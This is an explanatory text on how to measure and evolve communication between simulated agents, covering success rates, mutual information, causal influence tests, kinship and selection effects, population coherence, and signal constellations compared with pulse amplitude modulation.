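The *success rate* is the share of objects that the receiver gets right. With five objects, each mistake lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, and a blind guess is right 20 per cent of the time. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) instead measures success by how much communication closes the gap between performance without it and perfect performance. A pair with an 80 per cent success rate has closed 75 per cent of that gap.

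The 20 per cent figure applies to one pair chosen in advance. Lotito and colleagues' program reports the best of 400 pairs, some of which will do better by luck. If all the sender and receiver strategies in the five-object game were equally likely, about one random pair in 30 would get three or more objects right, which makes 13 or 14 pairs in the first generation. So 60 per cent success for the best pair at the start isn't evidence that evolution has achieved anything. The score is still accurate, because the lucky pair does communicate three objects and will do so again, so selection can favour it from the first generation.

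A success rate doesn't reveal which objects cause trouble. A *confusion matrix* does, by listing the answers for each object. The one below belongs to a pair whose sender uses the same signal for objects 4 and 5:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Object 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Object 2** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Object 3** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
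| **Object 4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Object 5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Correct answers lie on the diagonal. This partial pooling causes at least one mistake, so the pair's success rate is at most 80 per cent.

### Information without agreement

*Mutual information* measures how much one thing reveals about another. For objects *o* and signals *s*, it is

I(O; S) = Σ p(o, s) log₂ [p(o, s) / (p(o) p(s))]

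where p(o, s) is how often the object and the signal occur together, and p(o) and p(s) are how often each occurs at all. The result is in bits. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities, and identifying one of five equally likely objects takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. A sender with five distinct signals provides all of this. If objects 4 and 5 share a signal, then in two cases out of five the receiver still faces a choice between two objects, which is worth 1 bit. The average loss is 0.4 bits, and the signals carry the remaining 1.92.

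Suppose the sender uses a distinct signal for each of five objects, but the receiver answers 2 to the signal for object 1, 3 to the signal for object 2 and so on, and 1 to the signal for object 5. The signals still carry 2.32 bits, but the success rate is zero. Of the 120 ways to match five answers to five distinct signals, 44 get every object wrong and only one gets every object right.

The mutual information between object and answer is also 2.32 bits, since anyone who knew about the shift could work out the object from the answer. So, as in the two-object table, all the information can get through without any agreement on what the signals mean. Measuring both quantities is useful all the same, because together they help to locate a fault:

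| Pair | Errors | Success | Bits, object to signal | Bits, object to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect code | 0 | 100% | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Sender uses one signal for objects 4 and 5 | 1 | 80% | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| Sender has five signals, receiver answers 4 to two of them | 1 | 80% | 2.32 | 1.92 |
| Sender has five signals, receiver is one object ahead | 5 | 0% | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Sender has five signals, receiver always answers 3 | 4 | 20% | 2.32 | 0 |
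| Sender has one signal for everything | 4 | 20% | 0 | 0 |

Two of these pairs make the same number of errors, but the sender has to change in one and the receiver in the other. Even a confusion matrix can't distinguish these cases.

The same mismatch occurs between agents from different training runs. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, no two runs assigned tokens to states in the same way. The paper notes that a token from another run can be worse than no information, because the receiver maps it to the wrong state.

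Mutual information has another weakness when the signals are waves instead of tokens, because on a noiseless channel two waves that differ by a millionth count as different signals. Almost any one-neuron sender with a working connection therefore scores the full 2.32 bits in the first generation, before any selection. A better measure is how much information the receiver's answers carry about the objects. The linear regression pair whose weights multiply to 2 gets every object wrong, but its rounded answers (0, 1, 1, 2 and 2) carry 1.52 bits, because the receiver already separates the objects into three groups.

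Researchers often rescale mutual information to lie between 0 and 1, which can also mislead. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) examines messages about steering a vehicle. The normalised mutual information is 0.232 between the messages and the sector where the goal lies, and 0.218 between the messages and whether the vehicle already points the right way. The study also calculates *lift*, which is how much more accurately one can guess a property from the message than by always naming its most common value. Lift was 17.6 percentage points for the sector and only 0.3 for whether the vehicle points the right way. The normalised scores look alike because each has a different denominator, which depends on the property as well as on the message.

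### Whether the receiver uses the signal

A sender's messages can be informative even if the receiver ignores them. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) therefore separate *positive signalling*, in which an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from *positive listening*, in which messages change what another agent does. They trained pairs of agents on games in which the payoffs changed every round and the agents could exchange messages before each chose an action. When each agent had two actions to choose from, its messages gave some indication of its next action (mutual information 0.20).

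An agent's messages can correlate with its actions even when they communicate nothing. Lowe and colleagues trained agents while replacing every message with a random one before it arrived, so the messages could not have helped anyone. The mutual information between the agents' messages and actions was still 0.20, because the networks computed both from the same hidden layer. With a separate network for messages, the figure fell to 0.03.

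Lowe and colleagues test for listening directly by changing the message, keeping the receiver's other observations fixed, and measuring how much the probabilities of its actions change. They call this measure the *causal influence of communication*. Changing the message made practically no difference in 89 per cent of the two-action games and in nearly all of the eight-action games.

The five-object task doesn't need such an elaborate test, because the receiver's only input is the signal. A receiver that ignores the signal always gives the same answer and can be right about at most one object, so two correct answers prove that it uses the signal. Lowe and colleagues accept task success as an adequate measure in games of this kind. A score of zero is harder to interpret. The receiver that is always one object ahead uses the signal, but a regression receiver that always outputs 7 would get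 the same score. An experimenter can tell them apart by feeding in the five signals and checking whether the answers change.

Agents with other sources of information require more care. Montes-Gonzalez tested the food-searching robots in 100 new episodes with the signal working normally, with no signal, and with a signal that seemed to come from a random direction. The figures are the share of time that the robots spent on the food:

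| Evolved behaviour | Normal signal | No signal | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals when on the food | 0.588 | 0.460 | 0.353 |
| Never signals | 0.574 | 0.571 | 0.566 |
| Signals almost all the time | 0.600 | 0.103 | 0.203 |

All three runs did equally well in normal conditions, so performance alone doesn't show which robots were communicating. The large drop in the last row may not mean that the robots used information in the signal. Robots that evolved with a nearly constant signal may fail in silence simply because silence is new to them. Montes-Gonzalez included the random direction for this reason. The robots still receive a signal, but it no longer indicates where the partner is. Performance still fell by two-thirds, so those robots did rely on the direction.

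A signal can be informative but have little effect on success. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation*, evolved two robots in separate populations of 32, one for each role. A robot signals to its partner when it has reached the food, so the signal is informative. But turning it off barely changed the success rates, which went from 49.8 to 49.0 per cent for one robot and from 71.2 to 73.4 per cent for the other.

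When agents both send and receive, researchers can also test whether they read the signals in the same way. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) check in each round whether the sender would have responded to its own signal as the receiver did. In each of 1,000 runs, two agents learned a game with two states and two actions from rewards alone. By the end the agents always succeeded, but in about half the rounds the sender would have chosen the other action. In the runs where this happened, the agents had settled on two opposite codes, one for each direction. The check doesn't apply to Lotito and colleagues' senders, because they never receive signals.

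Many of the other measures now in use apply to messages made of several symbols. *CtD* (2026), for example, uses five, two of which assess whether individual symbols have consistent meanings, either in a fixed position or anywhere in the message. Another of the five, *context independence*, also works for single signals. For each object, it takes the signal that points to it most strongly, multiplies the probability of the signal given the object by the probability of the object given the signal, and then averages these products across objects. The sender with a shared signal for objects 4 and 5 scores 0.8, and any sender with five distinct signals scores 1, including the one whose receiver is always wrong. Like mutual information, then, context independence ignores whether the receiver is right. Measures of success have a different weakness when the objects are pictures because, according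 to *EmCom-Diffusion* (2026), agents can succeed even though their messages reflect little of what the pictures show.

### Comparing runs and testing again

*Generations to convergence* is the number of generations before the first error-free pair appears. Lotito and colleagues averaged it over 20 runs for each vocabulary size to compare the difficulty of their four settings. With five objects, both regression settings took a few tens of generations. With classification on a limited channel, no solution appeared within 10,000 generations, so Lotito and colleagues used only four objects for that setting in some comparisons. A failed run has no convergence time, and averaging only the successful runs makes a hard task look easier than it is, so it is also important to know how many runs succeeded. In Nunley's experiments, for example, only 112 of more than 2,000 runs reached a perfect score.

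That low rate partly reflects a strict scoring rule. Nunley tested each genome in 20 trials and scored it as 0.9 times its worst result plus 0.1 times its average. If the five objects counted as trials under this rule, a pair that got four of them right would score only 0.08 out of 1, compared with 0.06 for three, so almost the whole reward would depend on getting the fifth one right. The error count gives the same credit for each object, so it rewards partial success much more.

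Once a run is over, a second test can show whether the winning pair is as good as its score. This test is essential if chance affects the scores, because some winners will have been lucky. Without noise, repeating the same five objects is pointless because the networks would give exactly the same answers. In their experiments with noise, Lotito and colleagues sent each object another 20 times, for a total of 100 cases. Montes-Gonzalez first used 12 new episodes to pick a champion from the best robots of the last ten generations. Since the robot with the highest score could again have been lucky, Montes-Gonzalez then ran another 100 episodes to measure how good the champion was.

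Pairs face a harder test when they must communicate about objects that were not used during evolution. Lotito and colleagues numbered ten objects and evolved pairs on only some of them. After evolving on five, unlimited regression pairs communicated 7.9 of the ten on average, while unlimited classification pairs communicated exactly the five they had evolved on. A linear regression pair in effect learns a straight line, which also passes through or near the right answers for the unused objects. A classification receiver gains nothing during evolution from getting the outputs for unused objects right.

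## What makes evolution favour a common code

A sender that starts to vary its signal gains nothing until a receiver responds to the variation, and a receiver that responds to meaningless signals may do worse than one that ignores them. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* describes this as the main challenge in evolving communication, because selection can easily remove either trait before the other appears. The challenge is mild in the five-object task because its networks can do well only by communicating. In richer simulated worlds, agents have other ways to succeed, and researchers can add or remove a condition to see whether signalling still evolves.

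### A reason to signal

Miikkulainen and Li (2016), in *Evolving Artificial Language through Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, gave pairs of agents two tasks, hunting and mating. A pair succeeded only if both partners were ready. In some versions agents could sense a partner's readiness directly, and in others they had to rely on signals. Each new generation first practised with its parents and learned from rewards. The program then paired all the agents at random, scored them, and made the most successful ones the next parents.

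Miikkulainen and Li found that signalling did not evolve when agents could sense readiness directly, even though a signalling channel was available. Signalling did evolve when the agents lacked that sense for one or both tasks. The use of direct sensing is easier to evolve because it requires a change in only one agent, while signalling requires matching changes in two. But agents that had evolved signals for one task also used them in the other, even when they didn't need them there. Need therefore seems to matter most for getting signalling started.

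A common code can take a long time to evolve even when agents badly need one. *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication* describes a sample run in which simulated robots on an island reproduced only by chance for about the first 50 eras of 100,000 time steps each. The equations that governed the behaviour of an agent from era 48 had no term for a neighbour's signal, so its neighbours' signals could not have helped it. At about era 50, the robots' signals began to track their latitude, and reproduction rose.

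### Fixed roles

In Werner and Dyer's 1992 mating experiment, the females stood still on a grid. They could sense where a male was and emit one of eight three-bit signals. The males could move and receive signals but could not see the females. A male that reached a female's square produced offspring with her, so both parents passed on the traits that had brought them together.

At first the males wandered at random. Signals that guided their last step evolved before the rest, and the signals then became useful from further and further away. A small part of the code was useful on its own, because a male one square away needs only one correct instruction. Counting errors in the five-object task also makes a small part of the code useful on its own.

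Fixed roles also reduce what has to evolve. A female only has to produce signals and a male only has to interpret them, whereas an agent that does both needs two abilities, which may not match. Measuring how much this helped would require running the same task with interchangeable roles.

### Relatives and rivals

A signal that guides a mate benefits both parties, but a signal about food may not. Reggia et al., in *Conditions Enabling the Evolution of Inter-Agent Signaling*, note that advertising food to possible competitors is unlikely to benefit the signaller unless it ends up eating more. They consider close kinship the most plausible explanation for how costly signalling evolves. This explanation rests on *inclusive fitness*, which *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* describes as an individual's ability to survive combined with its ability to help its relatives.

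Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, tested relatedness and the level of selection together. They simulated colonies of ten robots in an arena three metres square, with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light lost a robot no points, but only eight robots fitted around the food, so a robot that attracted others might be pushed away.

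Each population had 100 colonies of ten robots and evolved for 500 generations. The robots in a colony were clones in half the experiments and unrelated in the other half. As parents, Floreano and colleagues selected either the best 200 of the 1,000 robots or all the robots in the best 20 colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times and compared the results with those from populations whose blue lights they had disabled. The last column of the table covers only the populations that came to signal near the poison, and gives the share of time that their robots signalled when they detected it.

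| Colony members | Who reproduced | Effect of blue light on foraging | Signalling at the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Better | 82.3% |
| Clones | Best individuals | Better | 18.3% |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Better | 24.0% |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Worse | – |

Clones have two advantages. They share an interest, because a robot that helps its neighbour helps a copy of its own genes. They also share a network, so a mutation that changes the signal or the response reaches every member of the colony at once. The robots in the third row had different genomes but reproduced only if their colony did well. They still evolved useful signals, so a shared interest can be enough without a shared network.

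With clones and selection of colonies, robots in 12 of the 20 populations signalled near the food, and blue light attracted them. In the other eight they signalled near the poison, and in seven of these blue light repelled them. These two opposite codes are equally good in the two-object signalling game, but here food signallers scored 259.6 on average and poison signallers 197.0, probably because a robot can keep signalling while it feeds. None of the eight switched to the better code in the last 200 generations. Four populations from the second and third rows did switch, where robots had rarely signalled at the poison and so had less to lose by switching.

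### Hiding information from competitors

In the fourth combination, unrelated robots competed as individuals, and the blue light made their colonies worse at foraging than colonies without it. The robots tended to emit light when far from the food. The light still attracted other robots in 17 of the 20 populations, although one would expect them to learn to avoid it or at least ignore it.

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) first made robots emit blue light at random, half the time. As the robots got better at finding food and staying there, they crowded around it, so the light was brightest near the food. From generation 9 on, blue light attracted the robots. It had become a *cue*, a source of information that its producers give away inadvertently.

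Mitri and colleagues then let the light evolve. They measured how much information it carried about the food's location, on a scale from 0, when light comes equally from all directions relative to the food, to 1, when its direction always reveals where the food is. The score rose to 0.12 by generation 16, then fell because robots that lit up near the food attracted competitors and left fewer offspring. After generation 52, robots were much less likely to emit light near the food than near the poison.

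The information never disappeared, however. Mitri and colleagues' explanation is that robots respond less to the light as it becomes less informative, so a robot that shines near the food attracts fewer rivals and selection against shining there weakens. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of the robots never emitted light near the food, but 11.2 per cent emitted it there more than half the time. The explanation is sensible, but the direct evidence for it is modest. The correlation between the robots' response to light and the strength of selection against shining near food averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 populations.

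Lotito and colleagues' senders and receivers share their scores and so have no such conflict. When their networks fail, the cause must lie elsewhere.

### Which task comes first

Animals use signals for several purposes, and a code that evolved for one might help or hinder another. Rawal, Boughman and Miikkulainen (2014), in *Evolution of Communication in Mate Selection*, evolved simulated predators that had to choose mates and hunt in pairs. Predators that started with mate selection and had hunting added later mastered both tasks much sooner than those that started with hunting or with both tasks. Their final code also used fewer symbols, and the message for readiness to mate often came to signal readiness to attack as well.

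Haley (2016), in *The Evolution of Language Groups among Cooperating Digital Predators*, ran the three sequences again, ten times each. The population had 64 predators, each with one of four traits, and each trait was compatible with two of the four. To choose mates, two predators exchanged two-bit messages. They succeeded if both agreed to mate when compatible or both refused when incompatible. In the hunting task, two predators started on opposite sides of the prey and had to land on it at the same moment, although each knew only its own distance from it. Haley introduced the second task once a quarter of the population succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts at the first.

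Mating alone took about half as many generations to evolve as hunting alone. But predators that evolved mating first were no quicker to master both tasks than those that evolved hunting first. Starting with both tasks at once was again the slowest. Haley suggests that evolving mating first left the population with more varied languages, which made it harder to coordinate a hunt.

The task itself may require some of that variety. Haley's networks have inputs for the partner's message, the distance to the prey and the current task, but none for the predator's own trait. A message can reveal the trait only if predators with different traits send different messages. Selection also took place separately within each trait group, which Haley mentions as another possible reason for the variety. The two studies used the same networks and tasks but reached different conclusions about the benefit of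 mating first, so the effect of order is much less certain than the effects of need and shared interest.

### From one pair to a population

None of these pressures guarantees that a whole population will use one code. A pair can communicate if its sender and receiver match, but a population agrees only if every sender can communicate with every receiver. Strict agreement also requires every sender to use the same signal for the same object.

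Lotito and colleagues' best-partner scoring creates no pressure towards a common code. Suppose that 12 of the 20 receivers use code A and the other 8 use code B, which swaps the signals for objects 1 and 2. A sender with code A makes no mistakes with receivers who share its code and two with each of the others, an average of 0.8. A sender with code B averages 1.2. Under best-partner scoring, both get a perfect 0, so only chance would remove either code. If the program averaged over partners instead, selection would favour code A among the senders, which would in turn favour it among the receivers, until code B died out.

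*Evolution of a Communication Code in Cooperative Tasks* (Rawal, Rajagopalan and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment with two predators. One could see the prey but not move, and the other could move but was blind. They swapped roles halfway through each episode, so both had to send and receive. Each message was a single number, and the predators evolved separately, with no genes in common. They learned to catch prey with only two commands each, such as "down" and "left", which was enough because the grid wrapped around at its edges. But they used different codes, one to guide the first predator and another to guide the second.

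Rawal and colleagues then used one sighted predator with two output channels and two blind predators, and swapped the blind predators' networks once per episode. Each network now had to respond correctly to messages from both channels, with no indication of which channel it was receiving. After evolution, both networks responded identically to the messages from each channel, although their connection weights were completely different. Mixing partners had produced agreement only among receivers, because the sighted predator never had to interpret a message and the blind ones never had to send one.

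When every agent both sends and receives, mixing may not be enough to produce a common code. Haley's predators belonged to one population, and each took part in about 94 random pairings per generation. Haley divided each final population into three groups by the messages the predators sent, and separately into three groups by how well they worked together. In six example populations, the two groupings agreed on whether two predators belonged in the same group for 50 to 84 per cent of all pairs. Two unrelated groupings into three equal parts would agree on 56 per cent, so in some populations sharing a language did not predict how well predators worked together. Haley concludes that predators can evolve to speak one language and respond to another.

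### New agents and old languages

A code also has to survive the replacement of its users. Dagan, Hupkes and Bruni (2020), in *Co-evolution of language and agents in referential games*, studied this with 16 senders and 16 receivers. A sender described an image of a coloured shape in up to five symbols, and a receiver had to pick it out from four images. The agents played with randomly chosen partners and learned their weights from these games by gradient descent. After every 5,000 rounds of training, the program replaced a quarter of each population.

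In one set of experiments, the newcomers were standard networks that started from scratch. Dagan and colleagues call this *cultural* evolution because each generation passes on its language but not its genes. In another set, the newcomers inherited a slightly mutated version of the most successful agent's wiring but still had to learn the language. The researchers measured each agent's success only up to the age of the youngest agent, which rewarded fast learning.

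All the populations came close to solving the task. Agents with evolving wiring described the same image more consistently. In one example, the number of messages senders used for an image fell from 11 to two. To separate the effects of wiring and language transmission, Dagan and colleagues also trained new receivers with senders that no longer changed. A receiver with evolved wiring learned best from a sender whose language had also passed through generations of learners. It did substantially worse when the sender had evolved wiring but had learned its language with only one partner.

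The two sets of experiments are harder to compare because the standard networks were LSTMs, a fairly complex recurrent design, while the evolving ones began with a single processing node. The best sender's wiring never changed from that starting form, so part of the improvement may come from the simpler initial design rather than from evolution.

### Agents that both speak and listen

Toquebiau and colleagues examined what makes agents in a population adopt the same symbols. Their agents learn by gradient descent instead of evolving, so the results apply to evolved populations only by analogy. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents see the same scene. The speaker sends one of 100 symbols to identify a target, and the listener must pick it out.

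Each agent uses the same two small networks for speaking and listening. One network turns an object into a list of numbers, the other turns a symbol into a list of numbers, and the agent calculates how similar the two lists are. As a listener, it chooses the object most similar to the symbol it receives. As a speaker, it favours a symbol that is much more similar to the target than to anything else in the scene. Whatever an agent learns in one role therefore affects its behaviour in the other.

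Both agents update their weights after every interaction. If it succeeded, the speaker becomes more likely to use the same symbol again, and if it failed, the speaker changes nothing. The listener learns which object was the target and reduces a loss with two parts:

loss = −log p(target | symbol) − 0.2 · log π(symbol | target)

Here p is the probability that the listener picks the target, and π is the probability that the listener would use the speaker's symbol for that target in that scene. The second part, the *imitation objective*, makes the listener more likely to speak as it has just heard another agent speak.

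To measure how far the agents agree, Toquebiau and colleagues define *population coherence* as the probability that two randomly chosen agents use the same symbol for the same target in the same scene. If u_w of the *N* agents use symbol *w*, it is

PC = Σ u_w(u_w − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

where the sum runs over all the symbols used. If seven of ten agents use one symbol and three use another, coherence is (42 + 6)/90, or 53 per cent. The measure says nothing about success. A population that uses one symbol for everything has a coherence of 100 per cent and communicates nothing.

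The next table gives success and coherence, in per cent, for populations of ten agents after two million interactions. In the last column, five agents only speak and five only listen.

| Scene | Both roles, with imitation | Both roles, no imitation | Fixed roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 colours | 99.1 / 93.2 | 99.5 / 76.5 | 97.4 / 5.8 |
| 2 objects in a photograph | 99.6 / 94.1 | 99.1 / 53.8 | 97.9 / 1.6 |
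| 10 faces | 97.4 / 82.7 | 98.6 / 68.4 | 88.5 / 13.8 |
| 10 everyday scenes | 96.5 / 81.9 | 97.9 / 66.5 | 82.6 / 10.1 |

The fixed-role agents understand one another well without anything like a common language, because synonyms don't confuse listeners. One speaker can use symbol 12 for a smiling face and another can use symbol 40, and a listener can learn both. Listeners are confused only if different speakers use the same symbol for different things. Agents that take both roles also have to choose symbols themselves, and what they have learned as listeners guides the choice.

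Imitation contributes less to a common code than the exchange of roles does. Adding it to the fixed-role population on the face task raised coherence only from 13.8 to 18.9 per cent. Imitation can also reduce success. On the same task, agents with both roles succeeded 98.6 per cent of the time without imitation, but only 89.3 per cent of the time when imitation had a weight of 1 instead of 0.2.

When roles are fixed, coherence depends heavily on the number of available symbols. Speakers in the face task reached 80.5 per cent coherence with ten symbols, which were too few to do the task well, but only 6.1 per cent with 500. This may partly explain why Werner and Dyer's females, which had eight signals, came to share a code despite their fixed role. The senders in the five-object task have no fixed list of signals, so many synonyms are possible. Scoring each sender by its average score across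 partners would penalise conflicting codes, but 20 senders might still use 20 different waves for object 3.

Agents with both roles continued to agree as the population grew. Toquebiau and colleagues compared populations on the photograph task after an average of 100,000 interactions per agent:

| Agents | Total interactions | Success | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500,000 | 99.0% | 91.2% |
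| 100 | 5 million | 97.4% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 50 million | 95.9% | 92.0% |

Coherence barely changes in the larger populations, but success is slightly lower because each agent meets more partners and a useful symbol takes longer to reach everyone.

A shared language was also easier for a newcomer to learn. Toquebiau and colleagues trained populations of 100 agents on the colour task with different weights for imitation, stopped when they reached 95 per cent success, and added a new agent that only listened. Without imitation, the newcomer needed about 10,000 interactions on average to reach the same success rate. With the strongest imitation, and the most conventional language, it needed fewer than 5,000. The newcomer probably learned faster with imitation because the other agents used fewer symbols and used each one more consistently. In populations of ten on the colour task, for example,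 about nine symbols made up 95 per cent of messages with imitation, compared with about 20 without it.

This gives a common language an advantage wherever newcomers have to learn it. Lotito and colleagues' networks inherit their codes instead of learning them, so being easy to learn doesn't help a code spread among them.

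## How a code takes shape over the generations

Lotito and colleagues found that, on a channel without noise, unlimited regression was the easiest of the four settings, followed by limited regression, unlimited classification and limited classification. The kind of decoding mattered more than the limit on amplitude. Even on a limited channel, regression needed only a few tens of generations for five objects.

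Vocabulary size mattered most for classification. On a limited channel, classification runs could solve four objects but not five. On an unlimited channel they could solve five, but they failed when Lotito and colleagues evolved pairs on seven of ten numbered objects, a task that both kinds of regression pair managed. The difference may come from the arithmetic of the two receivers. Going from five objects to ten only halves the error that the simplest regression pair can tolerate in the product of its weights. The chance that a classification receiver's random slopes fall into the right order drops much faster, from one in 24 for four objects to one in 5,040 for seven.

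A run that takes thousands of generations probably spends most of them on abandoned attempts rather than on refining one code. With five objects, the best score can improve at most five times, and the program restarts the populations after 50 generations without improvement. If the program follows that rule exactly, every successful code forms within 250 generations of a fresh start. The average score over 20 such runs can still climb gradually because different runs succeed at different times.

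### From overlapping waves to separate levels

In an example run with regression and a limited channel, the sender's first waves are triangular. They divide the available range so coarsely that the receiver confuses some objects. Over later generations, the waves flatten until they are constant, and their heights move apart until each object has its own level.

Moving two signals apart reduces the error count only if it changes how the receiver's output rounds. Suppose a receiver multiplies the height of a constant signal by 5 and rounds the result. Heights of 0.52 for object 2 and 0.58 for object 3 give 2.6 and 2.9, so the receiver answers 3 to both. If a mutation lowers the first height to 0.48, the output falls to 2.4 and the receiver gets object 2 right. Raising the second height to 0.62 would widen the gap just as much but correct nothing, because the new output of 3.1 still rounds to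 3. Most mutations also shift several heights at once, so a change that separates two objects can merge two others.

Lotito and colleagues don't explain why the waves straighten. A perfect code doesn't require straight waves, since a few runs ended with perfect codes made of triangular ones. One likely advantage of a constant wave is that the receiver can read it at any step, whereas a change in timing can make an alternating wave unreadable. Suppose every second sample is 0 and a receiver without memory takes its final reading from one of the other samples. If a mutation inserts a neuron that delays the signal by one step, the receiver reads a 0 for every object and can't tell them apart. The same delay does no harm to a receiver of constant waves.

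Changing the shape of a signal is risky because receivers have adapted to the old one. In *The rise and evolution of a referential code*, Chrupała (2026) simulated a larger change of this kind, based on the dance honeybees use to direct one another to food. Bees with horizontal combs point straight at the food. Bees on vertical combs cannot, so they convert the food's direction relative to the sun into an angle from the vertical. Each simulated colony had one inherited weight for how far its dancers used the vertical code and another for how far their followers did, so the colony could switch gradually.

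In favourable conditions, colonies made the switch reliably and kept communicating throughout. Whether they switched depended mainly on how much the colony gained from a vertical comb and on the size of mutations. Chrupała found that when mutations were small, it also mattered how closely changes in dancers and followers were coupled. Lotito and colleagues' senders and receivers mutate independently. Best-partner scoring helps them instead, because a new wave needs only one receiver that can read it.

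### Signals as points on a plot

Waves of different shapes are hard to compare by eye, so Lotito and colleagues also plotted each signal as a single point. Engineers call such a set of points a *constellation*. A signal with ten samples has ten coordinates, so it is a point, or *vector*, in ten-dimensional space. Drawing the constellation on paper requires finding the few directions in which the signals differ. Gallager describes the standard method, the Gram-Schmidt procedure, in *Vector spaces and signal space*, a chapter from a course on digital communication.

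The method uses the *inner product* of two signals, ⟨s, r⟩, which multiplies them sample by sample and adds up the results. The length of a signal, ‖s‖, is the square root of its inner product with itself. The first axis points along the first signal and has length 1:

φ₁ = s₁ / ‖s₁‖

The inner product of the second signal with φ₁ measures how far that signal reaches along the first axis. Subtracting this part leaves a remainder at right angles to the axis:

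r₂ = s₂ − ⟨s₂, φ₁⟩ φ₁

If anything remains of the second signal after subtracting its part along the first axis, dividing that remainder by its length gives the second axis. If the second signal is a larger or smaller copy of the first, nothing remains, so no new axis is needed. Lotito and colleagues treated any remainder shorter than 0.0001 as zero. The procedure repeats for each further signal, subtracting its parts along all the axes found so far. A signal's coordinates on the plot are its inner products with the axes.

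Suppose three constant signals of ten samples each have heights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The length of the first is 0.2 × √10, or 0.63, so every sample of φ₁ is 0.2/0.63, or about 0.316. The inner product of the second signal with φ₁ is 10 × 0.5 × 0.316, or 1.58. Subtracting 1.58 × 0.316 from each of its samples leaves 0, and the same happens with the third signal. The table adds a triangular wave that alternates between 0.9 and 0.1.

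| Signal | Position on axis 1 | Position on axis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.2 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Constant 0.5 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Constant 0.9 | 2.85 | 0 |
| Alternating 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.58 | 1.26 |

The constant signals lie on one line, each at √10 times its height. The alternating signal averages 0.5, so it has the same position on the first axis as the constant signal of height 0.5. It swings 0.4 above and below that average, which puts it well off the line.

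In a run that Lotito and colleagues describe as typical, again with regression and a limited channel, the best pair's five signals were spread over a plane in the first generation, some of them close together. For a number of generations after that, the signals lay on a line, but some neighbours were still close. In the final constellation the gaps were wider and the pair made no mistakes. The sender in the first generation's best pair must have had a self-connection. It had no hidden neurons, and a single neuron without a self-connection emits one wave shape at different sizes, so its signals always lie on a line.

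Five signals could occupy as many as five dimensions, but in every setting the evolved codes needed at most two. On an unlimited channel this is a mathematical necessity. When all the sender's neurons are linear, its signal for object *i* is

sᵢ = A + (i/5) B

where A is the wave that the biases would produce on their own and B is the wave that an input of 1 adds to it. However elaborate the wiring, every signal combines the same two waves, and two waves define at most a plane. Sigmoid neurons are not bound by this formula, so the low number of dimensions tells us something about evolution only on the limited channel.

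The distances on these plots can also mislead, because they are calculated from all ten samples and the receiver may not use them all. The alternating signal in the table ends on 0.1 and lies 1.79 from a constant signal of 0.1, almost twice the distance between the constant signals of 0.2 and 0.5. But a receiver that retains only the last sample would respond identically to the alternating signal and the constant signal of 0.1. Constant signals avoid this problem because any two of them differ by the same amount at every sample.

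### The resemblance to pulse amplitude modulation

Signals that differ only in size are the basis of *pulse amplitude modulation* (PAM), which Gallager (2006), in *Channels, modulation, and demodulation*, calls probably the simplest way to send digital data. The transmitter cuts a stream of bits into blocks of equal length and assigns a number to each possible block, so blocks of three bits need eight numbers. For each block, it sends a pulse of fixed shape multiplied by the block's number, and the receiver recovers the number from the size of the pulse. In most of the evolved codes, the object replaces the block of bits and the ten-step wave replaces the pulse.

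In standard PAM, engineers also space the levels evenly and centre them on zero, which reduces the energy needed for a given spacing. With five levels a distance *d* apart, the average squared level is 2*d*² if they are centred on zero, but 11*d*² if they run from *d* to 5*d*. A sender that simply passes on its input uses levels from *d* to 5*d*. The five-object task does not penalise large signals, so selection does not favour centred levels, and on the limited channel the sender cannot produce the negative values that centring requires.

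A single linear neuron already multiplies a fixed wave by a number that depends on the object, which helps explain the resemblance to PAM. NEAT starts from senders with one neuron, so on an unlimited channel the first generation uses PAM, although its receivers mostly cannot decode it yet.

Senders with other options can evolve different codes. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023) placed a sender and a receiver on a ring with five sites, only one of which contained food. Only the sender could detect the food, and its signals reached the receiver only while both were in a nest area. The researchers evolved 40 populations of 1,000 pairs for 25,000 generations. They expected senders to indicate the food site by the signal's amplitude, which could vary continuously.

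Amplitude hardly varied, and fixing it at a constant value made no difference to performance. The information was in the timing. In 38 of the 40 populations, receivers did worse when Bernard and colleagues shifted the start of the signal, and in 21 they did worse when its duration was constrained. Timing carried information because a sender returned to the nest sooner when the food was nearby. Its arrival time was therefore related to the food's location before any code existed, and receivers only had to respond to it.

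Bernard and colleagues then made the senders move at a fixed speed, so that timing carried no information. Amplitude codes now evolved in all 40 populations. They took 42 times as many generations as timing codes to beat the best performance possible without communication, but their receivers eventually spent 51 per cent of the scored time at the food, compared with 47 per cent for receivers that relied on timing. When timing could carry information, evolution had favoured the code that was easier to reach over one that worked better.

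In the five-object task, amplitude is the easy option. The robots in *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication* also began with a readily available quantity. In 99 of 100 runs, they evolved a simple code in which a signal's value corresponded directly to something about the sender, such as its latitude. Only nine populations went on to evolve a more complicated code that conveyed both of a robot's coordinates over the same channel.

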